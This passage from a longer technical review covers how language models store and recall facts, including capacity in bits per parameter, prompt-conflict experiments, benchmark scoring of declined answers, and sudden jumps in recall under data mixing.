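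Recall differs greatly between kinds of fact, which the overall scores do not show. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly. On capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters scored 85 percent or more. A small model can therefore appear to have good factual recall or none, depending on the questions.

Frequency probably explains much of this difference, since most countries appear in far more training documents than most books do. Some answers are also easier to guess. A model could almost guess France's official language from the country's name. The 532 athletes share only 33 possible answers, compared with 279 for the 500 books. Fouilhé and colleagues report accuracy without subtracting a no-knowledge baseline, so the scores for different kinds of fact are not directly comparable as measures of recall.

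More training text does not always improve recall. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Base family, recall rose from 28 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 64 percent at 14 billion. The family was trained on 120 times as much text as Pythia, yet its largest model scored only 11 points higher than Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model. Mistral's Ministral-3 Base reached 78 percent after training on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of Qwen3's 36 trillion. The choice of text and the training method presumably matter too.

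### Prompts that contradict a fact

Some studies test stored knowledge by putting a false statement in the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models, for example, that the capital of Poland was London, and then asked for Poland's capital. The models were more likely to give the real capital when the country appeared often in their training data.

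Fouilhé and colleagues repeated this experiment on their 31 models and added the other five kinds of fact. Larger models generally gave the stored answer more often. The rank correlation between size and the share of stored answers was 0.53 overall and about 0.8 for book authors, company founders and athletes' sports.

This correlation mixes two effects. A model that answers "London" may never have stored Warsaw, or it may have stored Warsaw and followed the prompt instead. Prompts without a false statement help separate these cases. Small Pythia models recalled no book authors even on those prompts, so their answers to the contradictory prompts can't show that the prompt overrode a stored fact. For capitals, most models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had stored the right answer, so the prompt did conflict with a stored fact.

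The wording of the prompt could change which answer the model preferred. In one test, Qwen3-14B never preferred the real capital to the false one when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but it did in 95 percent of cases when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words for another country. The stored facts were the same both times, so someone who tried only the first wording could wrongly conclude that the model had stored no capitals.

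In Pythia, this sensitivity to wording grew with size. The gap between the best and worst of five wordings was 23 points at 160 million parameters and 90 points at 12 billion. Rewording the prompt can change whether a large model gives its stored answer or the one in the prompt, but it can do little to improve recall in a small model that has stored few facts.

Irrelevant text also changed the results. When Fouilhé and colleagues placed 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia 2.8B followed the prompt in 93 percent of its answers, up from 29 percent. The same text lowered that share by 39 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Base. Further training after the main phase also had inconsistent effects. On average, it raised the share of stored answers by 21 percentage points in Ministral-3 Instruct and lowered it by 13 in Qwen3.

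The link with frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These two models were trained on so much text that they may have stored even rare countries' capitals securely, or the study's general word-frequency list may not match their training data. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the stored capital in fewer than 3 percent of cases for both rare and common countries, which left almost no variation for frequency to explain.

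### Current scores on fact benchmarks

Short-answer benchmarks let researchers compare much larger models. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 difficult factual questions selected from an earlier OpenAI test, with repeated questions removed and wrong answers corrected. Two technical reports from DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), give scores on this benchmark for models of known size.

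| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 30.1 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 8 to 16 billion | 45 trillion | 42.3 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 55.2 |

All three are mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward layers are split into many parts, called experts, with each token passing through only a few. Their scores rise with the total number of parameters. V4.1-Flash scored 13 points below V4-Pro on this test of specific facts, although DeepSeek describes its base model as comparable to V4-Pro's in world knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters.

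*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* finds the same pattern in 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. On its 1,400 questions, accuracy rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41 percent for active parameters. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use.

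Part of this trend comes from how Bojie Li, the study's author, chose the questions. Li sorted them into seven equal tiers using six reference models of increasing size. A question went into a tier if that tier's reference model answered it correctly and the next smaller one did not. Li also dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong.

The reference models for the first and fifth tiers have 0.5 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The sorting alone places them four tiers apart, a difference of 57 points, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size. Li's result of 16 points is therefore close to what the design would produce. The other models could have departed from this pattern but mostly did not, so the study supports a ranking by size. It is weaker evidence for the exact slope.

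Li also tested whether newer models recall more facts at the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by an estimated 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But on reasoning tests, small models have quickly caught up with older large ones. A general method can improve a model's reasoning on many problems at once, but the model still has to store each arbitrary date.

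The best commercial models have improved quickly on factual questions, though their makers do not publish their sizes. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on specialist subjects. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39 percent. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Larger networks, better data, or more reasoning before each answer may each explain part of this gain.

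Scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. When the research group Epoch AI gave models only the questions from *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. Epoch AI now also tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty. In the models it retested, this lowered the average share of questions declined from 15 percent to under 1 percent.

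Google's official score for the same benchmark treats declined questions differently, taking the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. A model that attempts half of the questions and gets 80 percent of those right scores 40 percent with Epoch AI's method and 53 percent with Google's. The top score when the benchmark appeared, 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, used Google's method, so it can't be compared directly with plain accuracy.

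### Errors that do not depend on size

Kalai and colleagues' link between facts seen once and invented birthdays builds on a proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the total probability it gives a group of statements matches their share of real text.

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the data no longer contains that fact. Similarly, the next birthday statement someone writes has about a 20 percent chance of giving a birthday missing from the data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays that are not in the data. It has no basis for distinguishing the true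 ones, and only one of 365 possible dates is correct for each person, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

The proof uses the facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many facts are missing from it. The unavoidable errors concern these missing facts, and a model may well have stored the ones that appear once. The proof does not depend on the number of parameters, so a network large enough to store every birthday in its data would still make up others.

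Kalai and Vempala also note that their proof gives no reason to expect errors on facts that usually appear several times in the training data, such as references to publications. The proof therefore doesn't imply that the invented references Smith and colleagues found in small models were unavoidable, which fits the finding that larger models invent fewer of them.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) later gave a proof that compares generating text with classifying statements. It covers both arbitrary facts and patterns in the data that a model is too limited to learn. It also allows for prompts and for answers such as "I don't know".

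Kalai and colleagues also explain why further training often fails to remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, each wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. At 75 percent the penalty is 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

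The main index of AA-Omniscience similarly penalizes wrong answers but not declining to answer. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led this index, although Claude Fable 5.1 had answered more questions correctly. The leaderboard also lists how often models give a wrong answer when they fail to give the right one. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. Llama 3.2 1B, about the same size, produced mostly unverifiable references in the study by Smith and colleagues, though the prompt there asked for a list and nothing else. A small model may have stored few facts, but whether it invents the missing ones also depends on its training and on whether the prompt allows it to decline.

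## How many facts a model of a given size can hold

Small released models recall few obscure facts, perhaps because they have no room for more. To test this, researchers train models on random facts and measure each model's capacity, the largest amount of arbitrary information it can hold, usually expressed in bits per parameter.

### Counting facts in bits

Specifying one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, and the bits for independent facts add up. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* uses artificial biographies in which each attribute is chosen at random from a known range, so the total number of bits for one person is easy to calculate.

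| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The work city adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 70 million parameters can hold 140 million bits. If the question supplies the name and the network only has to supply the attributes, it has room for

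140,000,000 ÷ 47.6 ≈ 2.9 million people

Allen-Zhu and Li also count knowledge of the names, of which 160 million are possible. A model that has learned which N of them occur can give each a probability of 1 in N instead of 1 in 160 million. This knowledge amounts to log₂(160,000,000 / N) bits per person, or about 5.9 bits when N is 2.6 million. Each person then takes 53.5 bits, and the network has room for about 2.6 million people. Even without the pronouns, that makes 13 million facts, so small networks have room for many facts.

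Models learn some facts only partly, so the researchers calculate the stored bits by subtracting the model's loss on the attributes, in bits, from the 47.6. Suppose a model has narrowed a birthplace from 200 cities to 10 equally likely ones. Its loss is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so it is counted as storing 4.3 of the 7.6 bits, although it would name the right city only one time in ten. The number of stored bits therefore does not directly determine the number of correct answers.

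A counting argument, which *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) sets out briefly, puts an upper limit on capacity. If each parameter is a number with b bits, W parameters have 2^(bW) possible settings. If there are F facts with V possible answers each, the answers can combine in V^F ways. A network that can store any of these combinations needs a different setting for each, so

bW ≥ F log₂ V

With 16-bit parameters, no training method can store more than 16 bits per parameter. Trained networks stay far below this limit.

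### About 2 bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models based on OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on biographies of up to 10 million people. Each person's facts appeared 1,000 times in training, mostly in different wordings. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3, regardless of depth or width. When the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. The best models still stored at least 2 bits per parameter when the researchers replaced the biographies with random ID strings and varied the strings' number, length and range of values.

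This figure depends on how often the model sees each fact in training. After 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the 70-million-parameter network could hold facts about roughly 1.3 million people.

The design of the network mattered less. With 1,000 exposures, models without feed-forward layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts too. With 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by more than a third. Ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts, which used less than 9 percent of their parameters for each token. This fits the evidence from released models that the total number of parameters predicts recall better than the number used per token.

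When the researchers rounded the parameters of trained models from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, capacity hardly changed, so the 8-bit models held about a quarter of the theoretical maximum for their precision. At 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter excludes embedding parameters for tokens that never occur in the data. The biographies use only 3,275 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so a model usually listed at 124 million parameters is counted as having 88 million. Counting all 124 million would lower the figure to 1.4 bits per parameter.

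From these results, Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They estimate that these sources contain about 20 billion words, but they judged rather than measured how much knowledge those words hold.

Two months later, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) published a less optimistic estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. They trained models with up to 0.5 billion parameters on real company records and looked for the largest set of facts each model could reproduce with at least 95 percent accuracy. This set grew in proportion to the size of the model. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, levelling off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models reproduced almost no facts accurately.

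In a similar experiment on Wikidata, a public database, Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to store all 15 billion triples, or about 67 parameters per triple. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, which suggests that a smaller model would be enough. At that rate, 400 billion parameters could store the triples even if every answer were one of 100 million equally likely options, or 26.6 bits per triple. The Wikidata estimate is rough because it extrapolates from models some 2,000 times smaller.

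### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) divide what a model learns into "unintended memorization", which is information about the specific training dataset, and generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data. They measure memorization by comparing how many bits it takes to encode a text using the model with how many it takes using a reference model that captures only the general patterns.

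In the Conti example, suppose the reference model gives Florence a probability of 17 percent, so the word takes 2.6 bits to encode, and the trained model gives it 90 percent, so it takes 0.2 bits. The 2.4-bit difference counts as unintended memorization. This measure differs from factual recall, because a good reference model would already give a high probability to Paris as the capital of France. That fact would therefore count as generalization, although it can't be inferred from other patterns.

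To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which leave nothing to generalize. A set of N strings, each with S tokens from a vocabulary of V, contains

N × S × log₂ V bits

One string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added strings, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at its capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure was 3.51 with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9 percent. *How much can language models memorize?*, the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026, keeps the estimate of 3.6.

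With ordinary text, unintended memorization grew with the dataset until the model's capacity was full. It then fell as the dataset grew further and the model began to generalize, probably because general patterns help predict more of the texts. When the dataset was very large, generalization could explain the training passages that the researchers extracted, so a model that reproduces a training passage has not necessarily memorized it.

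The studies differ in their data, training and ways of counting, so it is unclear why random strings give a higher figure than biographies. Training time does affect the measurement. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies the same method to adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained while the original model's parameters stay fixed. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits per parameter.

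With the largest set of strings, however, adapters for several smaller models scored zero. One of these adapters had learned the overall statistics of random tokens, which reduced the number of bits needed to encode an unseen string from 1,068 to about 840. But after 16,000 training steps, it still needed at least 704 bits for every training string, the number needed without memorization, so it had not learned any individual strings. A longer run might have given a different result, so such measurements are lower limits on capacity.

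### A width that grows with the logarithm

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the idea that models store a fixed number of bits per parameter. They trained one-layer transformers on random triples. Every entity was the subject of three relations, each with a random entity as its object, and every entity and relation was a single token.

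For 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 triples, the researchers looked for the smallest width at which a model got every triple right. The width, d, is the length of the model's vectors. Each triple had up to 40,000 exposures, and an automated search tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The smallest sufficient width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, N:

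d ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

As the number of facts increased 64-fold, from 780 to 49,920, the model's width rose only from 9 to 19. Neither a straight line nor a power law fit the data. At the largest size, the attention and feed-forward layers had only 4,617 parameters.

These layers are too small to hold the facts. Choosing one of 16,640 entities takes 14 bits, so the 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. At 32 bits each, the layers' 4,617 parameters can hold only 148,000 bits. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which has a row of 19 numbers for every entity and relation, or about 316,000 numbers.

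Basareh and colleagues also calculate the bits per parameter with the embedding table included.

| Facts | Smallest width | Embedding's share of parameters | Bits per parameter, without embedding | Bits per parameter, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

For the six largest datasets, the total stays between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, so the result is consistent with capacity growing linearly with parameter count. Each new entity adds three facts but also a new row of parameters. At the largest size, three facts contain 42 bits and a row has 19 parameters, which gives 2.2 bits per parameter.

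Basareh and colleagues suggest that large language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates. Their total count gives little support for this, since it matches Allen-Zhu and Li's figure despite up to 40 times as many exposures.

Another experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 and made the vocabulary smaller. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the embedding table had far fewer rows, and the model needed a width of 45. These widths imply about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second, where the embedding held only a quarter of the parameters. With the smaller table, the layers had to store more, but the number of bits per parameter changed little.

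The results for depth fit the same pattern. At a width of 8, a model with 16 layers memorized 4,850 facts, less than seven times the 730 memorized by a model with one layer. But the amount memorized works out to between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at all seven depths tested.

An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary and builds names from several tokens, so its embedding table can't grow with the number of facts, N. By the counting argument, the number of parameters in its layers must eventually grow at least in proportion to N. A layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so at a fixed depth the width must eventually grow at least as fast as √N, and the logarithmic rule can't hold indefinitely.

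Capacity is not always 2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues also tested the newer OLMo-3 design, which memorized 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of about 14. OLMo-3's result is about 5.3 bits per parameter if the network has one embedding table for input and output, or 2.7 if it has two.

Tuning also made a large difference. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75, so models stored fewer bits per parameter as the dataset grew. Fully tuned models needed less width for a dataset in which every relation was symmetric, so that half the facts followed from the other half, than for random facts. The less tuned models didn't benefit from this regularity and needed just as much width as for random facts. This may explain why Lu and colleagues found that learning the same facts in both directions was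 as hard for a model as learning unrelated facts.

### Why √N parameters are enough in theory

Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can memorize the labels of N input sequences. For a million sequences, this suggests roughly 1,000 parameters. They also proved that the number of parameters needed grows at least as fast as √N.

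The proof relies on very precise parameters, each needing about √N bits. For a million yes-or-no labels, 1,000 parameters with 1,000 bits each provide a million bits, which is just enough. Roughly speaking, a 1,000-bit parameter can store 1,000 labels, one per bit, if the network can read out the right bit.

Real networks usually have 16-bit or 32-bit parameters. At 16 bits, 1,000 parameters can store only 16,000 bits, and a million labels need at least 62,500 parameters. At any fixed precision, the minimum number of parameters grows in proportion to N. The √N result is therefore compatible with a fixed capacity in bits per parameter.

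The proof also uses an unusual network, with a width of 14 and a depth that grows with √N. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that gradient descent would find them. The small gain that Morris and colleagues saw from 32-bit numbers suggests that ordinary training makes little use of extra precision.

Kajitsuka and Sato's √N minimum applies when the input vectors are given. In Basareh and colleagues' experiment, training adjusts the embeddings and stores most of the information there, so the layers can seem to grow more slowly than the minimum allows.

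### Capacity and recall in ordinary text

A model can't recall more information than its parameters hold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses this limit to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from how many rare facts they recall. The estimates are rough, with a 90 percent prediction interval that runs from about a third of the estimated size to about three times it.

Recall is harder to predict from size. A model's parameters must also support grammar and skills such as reasoning, and the capacity figure does not determine how much room these leave for facts or which facts the model will store.

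Some facts in ordinary text also appear far more often than others. The 2-bit figure requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact, while many obscure facts appear only a few times. Other training text can lower capacity further. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when biographies that appeared too rarely to be learned made up seven eighths of the training text, capacity for the remaining biographies fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures.

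Capacity figures also include facts that a model stores but can't retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored almost 2 bits per parameter even when trained on a single biography per person, although such models can answer few questions about those people. When the wording of the biographies varied, only models close to their capacity limit did noticeably worse on questions, by a factor of about 1.2.

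These limits help explain the poor recall of small released models. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model completed only 13 percent of 2,146 factual sentences correctly. Even at 20 bits per fact, the whole set would take about 43,000 bits, and a network that size could hold roughly 320 million at 2 bits per parameter. The model had room for these facts, but they were a tiny part of its training text. Many may have appeared too rarely to be learned, or the model may have used its capacity for other material that lowered the loss more.

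## When recall appears suddenly at a certain size

A model can have enough capacity to store a set of facts and still recall none of them. In some experiments, recall stays at the level of guessing as models grow, then rises steeply over a narrow range of sizes. Researchers first debated such jumps in language models' general abilities, and that debate produced a check that is useful for studying factual recall.

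### Jumps created by all-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples was performance on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25 percent. In three model families, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues suggested that answering knowledge questions on many subjects might require a model above this threshold.

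The evidence for a sharp threshold was weak. The Gopher family had no model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, and the Chinchilla family had none between 7 and 70 billion, so the rise could have been gradual. Wei and colleagues also noted that scores on the TriviaQA benchmark rose smoothly with size.

Results from BIG-bench, a set of more than 200 tests, suggest that knowledge usually grows smoothly too. Its creators reported that tasks that relied on knowledge or memorization tended to improve gradually, while jumps were more common in tasks with several steps or all-or-nothing scoring. When Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand, they put general knowledge and questions from Wikidata in the smooth group, but knowledge of Hinduism in the emergent group. Such sorting is partly a matter of judgement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports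 that BIG-bench's creators saw a jump in a periodic table task that Wei and colleagues classed as smooth.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose that a model's probability of getting one token right, q, rises smoothly with size. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, accuracy is roughly

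q^L

treating the tokens as independent. For a five-token answer, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3 to 33 and then to 77 percent. The average number of wrong tokens falls more evenly, from 2.5 to 1 and then to 0.25. On a small test, an accuracy of 3 percent can also look like zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple choice. On arithmetic problems, the jump in performance across OpenAI's GPT-3 models disappeared when the researchers counted wrong tokens instead. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

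Tests of recall can produce the same illusion, because dates and names often have several tokens. Scores can also jump when the answer is a single token. If a model always outputs the city it assigns the highest probability, its answer changes from wrong to right as soon as the correct city becomes the most probable, even if the probabilities are changing slowly.

Repeating the measurement with a continuous score can show whether the scoring created the jump. For invented facts, the loss on the answer works well because its baseline for a model that hasn't learned the fact is known. If the loss falls steadily while accuracy stays near zero, the models were already improving before the jump. If the loss stays at the baseline and then drops, the scoring did not create the jump. When Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six BIG-bench tasks, it improved even among models whose accuracy was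 close to random.

Some jumps remain even with a continuous score. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Du and colleagues on models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, in which jumps on MMLU remained with two continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models of the same size that differed only in their random seed fell into two clusters, one successful and one not, even with a continuous score. A graph with one training run per size can therefore show a jump because one run happened to succeed.

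### Invented biographies in web text

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* tests for a jump in recall under controlled conditions. Gu and colleagues mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The biographies followed Allen-Zhu and Li's design, with five sentence patterns for each attribute. The mixing ratio, r, is the share of training tokens that came from the biographies. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and requiring the exact answer.

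They first trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, using the design of the Pythia family. As model size increased, accuracy jumped from near zero to above 60 percent at all four ratios they tried, from 0.1 to 0.4. The jump occurred at a smaller size when the ratio was higher.

They then kept the size at 70 million parameters and varied the ratio.

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy, average of three runs |
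|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The 0.4 percent at the top of the table is about what random guessing among the valid answers would score (0.44 percent on average). These models had learned to answer with a city or an employer from the right list but had learned almost nothing about individuals, which is statistical generalization without recall. A larger model trained only on web pages scored zero because it had never seen the lists.

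Limited capacity can't explain the failure. The attributes of all 320,000 people contain about 15 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could store 140 million.

Too few exposures can't explain it either. Raising the ratio also shows the model each biography more often, so Gu and colleagues ran a comparison in which every model saw the biographies about 400 times. Accuracy was 0.5 percent at a ratio of 0.2, 40 percent at 0.4 and 87 percent at 0.8. In another run, they kept the ratio at 0.2 and trained 16 times as long as in the first experiment, but accuracy was still near zero after about 3,000 exposures to each person.

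Longer training helps at higher ratios, but the amount needed rises steeply as the ratio falls. According to a curve fitted to ratios between 0.3 and 0.55, halving the ratio multiplies the training needed to reach 40 percent accuracy by about 14. It would only double if the number of exposures were all that mattered. At 0.25, the models needed more than 2.9 times as much training as the curve predicts. A model below the threshold might still learn the facts eventually, but only after an impractical amount of training.

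The jump also appears in validation loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. Variation between random seeds is unlikely to explain it, at least for the 70-million-parameter models in the table, where the standard deviation across three runs was at most about 3 percentage points. Changing the batch size and learning rate did not remove the pattern.

The evidence for a threshold in size comes only from models with up to 410 million parameters. Gu and colleagues also trained models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but varied only the mixing ratio, with at most 20,000 people and 2 billion training tokens. Recall in those models showed a similar jump as the ratio changed. The tests used the same sentence patterns as the training data, so they show that a model had stored the facts, but not whether it could answer differently worded questions about them.

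Models can learn general rules as suddenly as they learn facts. The researchers added a small number of problems that asked for the largest of 30 numbers, and the ability to solve them also appeared suddenly. One 70-million-parameter model reached 60 percent accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. There are 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so it must have learned a general method. A sudden rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model has memorized anything.

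### Why a model leaves facts out

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a well-trained model as an ideal learner with a limited number of bits, each used where it lowers the total loss most.

Consider the facts first. Suppose that a given fact supplies the answer to a fraction p of the predictions in the biographies. Storing one bit about it lowers the loss by one bit each time the fact comes up. Biographies make up a share r of the training text, so averaged over all the text, the gain is

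r × p

If all facts are equally common, every bit of information about them is equally useful to store. The number of facts a model trained only on them stores therefore grows in proportion to its size, and recall doesn't appear suddenly at a certain size.

Web text is different because some of its patterns are far more useful than others. The first bits go to patterns that occur everywhere, such as basic grammar, and later bits go to rarer ones. Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text follows a power law, C + A/m^α, where m is the number of bits spent on it and A, C and α are constants. One more bit then lowers the overall loss by

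(1 − r) × αA / m^(α+1)

This gain shrinks as m grows. As long as it exceeds r × p, the gain from storing facts, the model uses all its capacity for web text. Once it falls to r × p, the next bit is better used on the facts, so all further capacity goes to them until the model has stored them all. Any remaining capacity then goes to web text.

Suppose there are 100,000 facts, each with 1,024 equally likely answers. Each fact takes 10 bits to store, so all of them take 1 million bits. If each fact appears in a 25-token sentence with a one-token answer, a given answer comes up once every 2.5 million biography tokens. With a mixing ratio of 0.1, that is once every 25 million tokens overall, so each bit used to store the facts lowers the average loss by 40 billionths of a bit per token.

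Suppose also that web text gives the same gain once the model has used 10 million bits on it, and that α is 0.283, the value Gu and colleagues measured for FineWeb-Edu.

| Capacity, million bits | Spent on web text | Spent on facts | Gain from another bit on web text, billionths | Share of fact bits stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 97 | none |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | none |
| 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | half |
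| 11 | 10 | 1 | 40 | all |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 18 | all |

The smallest model in this table has enough capacity to hold all the facts five times over, but it stores none of them. As capacity increases from 10 to 11 million bits, the number of facts stored rises linearly from none to all. That is only a 10 percent increase in capacity, so the rise looks like a jump on a graph that covers models of very different sizes.

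If the mixing ratio falls to 0.05, each bit about a fact is worth only 20 billionths, and the threshold moves up to about 18 million bits. In general, when r is small, the critical ratio for a model with capacity M follows a power law:

critical r ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With α at 0.283, a model with ten times the capacity can learn the same facts at about one nineteenth of the mixing ratio.

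To test this prediction, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, some of which appeared far more often than others. For each model size, they looked for the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80 percent. This threshold decreased as a power of model size, with a measured exponent of 1.15, while the theory predicts 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger could recall facts that were roughly 14 times rarer.

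Smith and colleagues' formula for scholarly references gives a much larger figure, but it counts publications on a topic rather than mentions of a single fact.

The theory describes an ideal learner after unlimited training, so it can't explain why training time grows so steeply near the threshold. It also assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) relaxes this assumption in a related theory, in which different kinds of text share common knowledge but each has its own rare knowledge. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) builds on Gu and colleagues' account and reports that the capacity a model allocates to different subjects does not grow in proportion to the model's size.

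### Two ways to get below the threshold

According to the theory, a model that ignores a set of facts should start to learn them if each fact appears more often, even when the mixing ratio stays the same. Gu and colleagues tried two ways to make each fact appear more often.

The first was to discard some of the facts so that the rest appeared more often. They trained models with 410 million parameters on biographies of up to 1.28 million people, always with a mixing ratio of 0.2.

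| People kept in the training data | Accuracy across all 1.28 million people |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

Removing 560,000 people raised the number of recalled facts almost a hundredfold. Removing more people lowered the number, because the model had already learned most of what remained. With 320,000 people, the highest possible score was 25 percent.

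Raising the ratio to 0.3 with all 1.28 million people left accuracy on the biographies at the baseline, and the average score on five general benchmarks fell 2.1 points below that of a model trained only on web text. With 720,000 people and a ratio of 0.2, the drop was 1.1 points.

The second remedy keeps all the facts but states them more briefly. Gu and colleagues collected Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 real people, with ten paraphrases of each. They added short entries that contained only a name, birth date and occupation, and kept the overall mixing ratio at 0.1. They then continued training a partly trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

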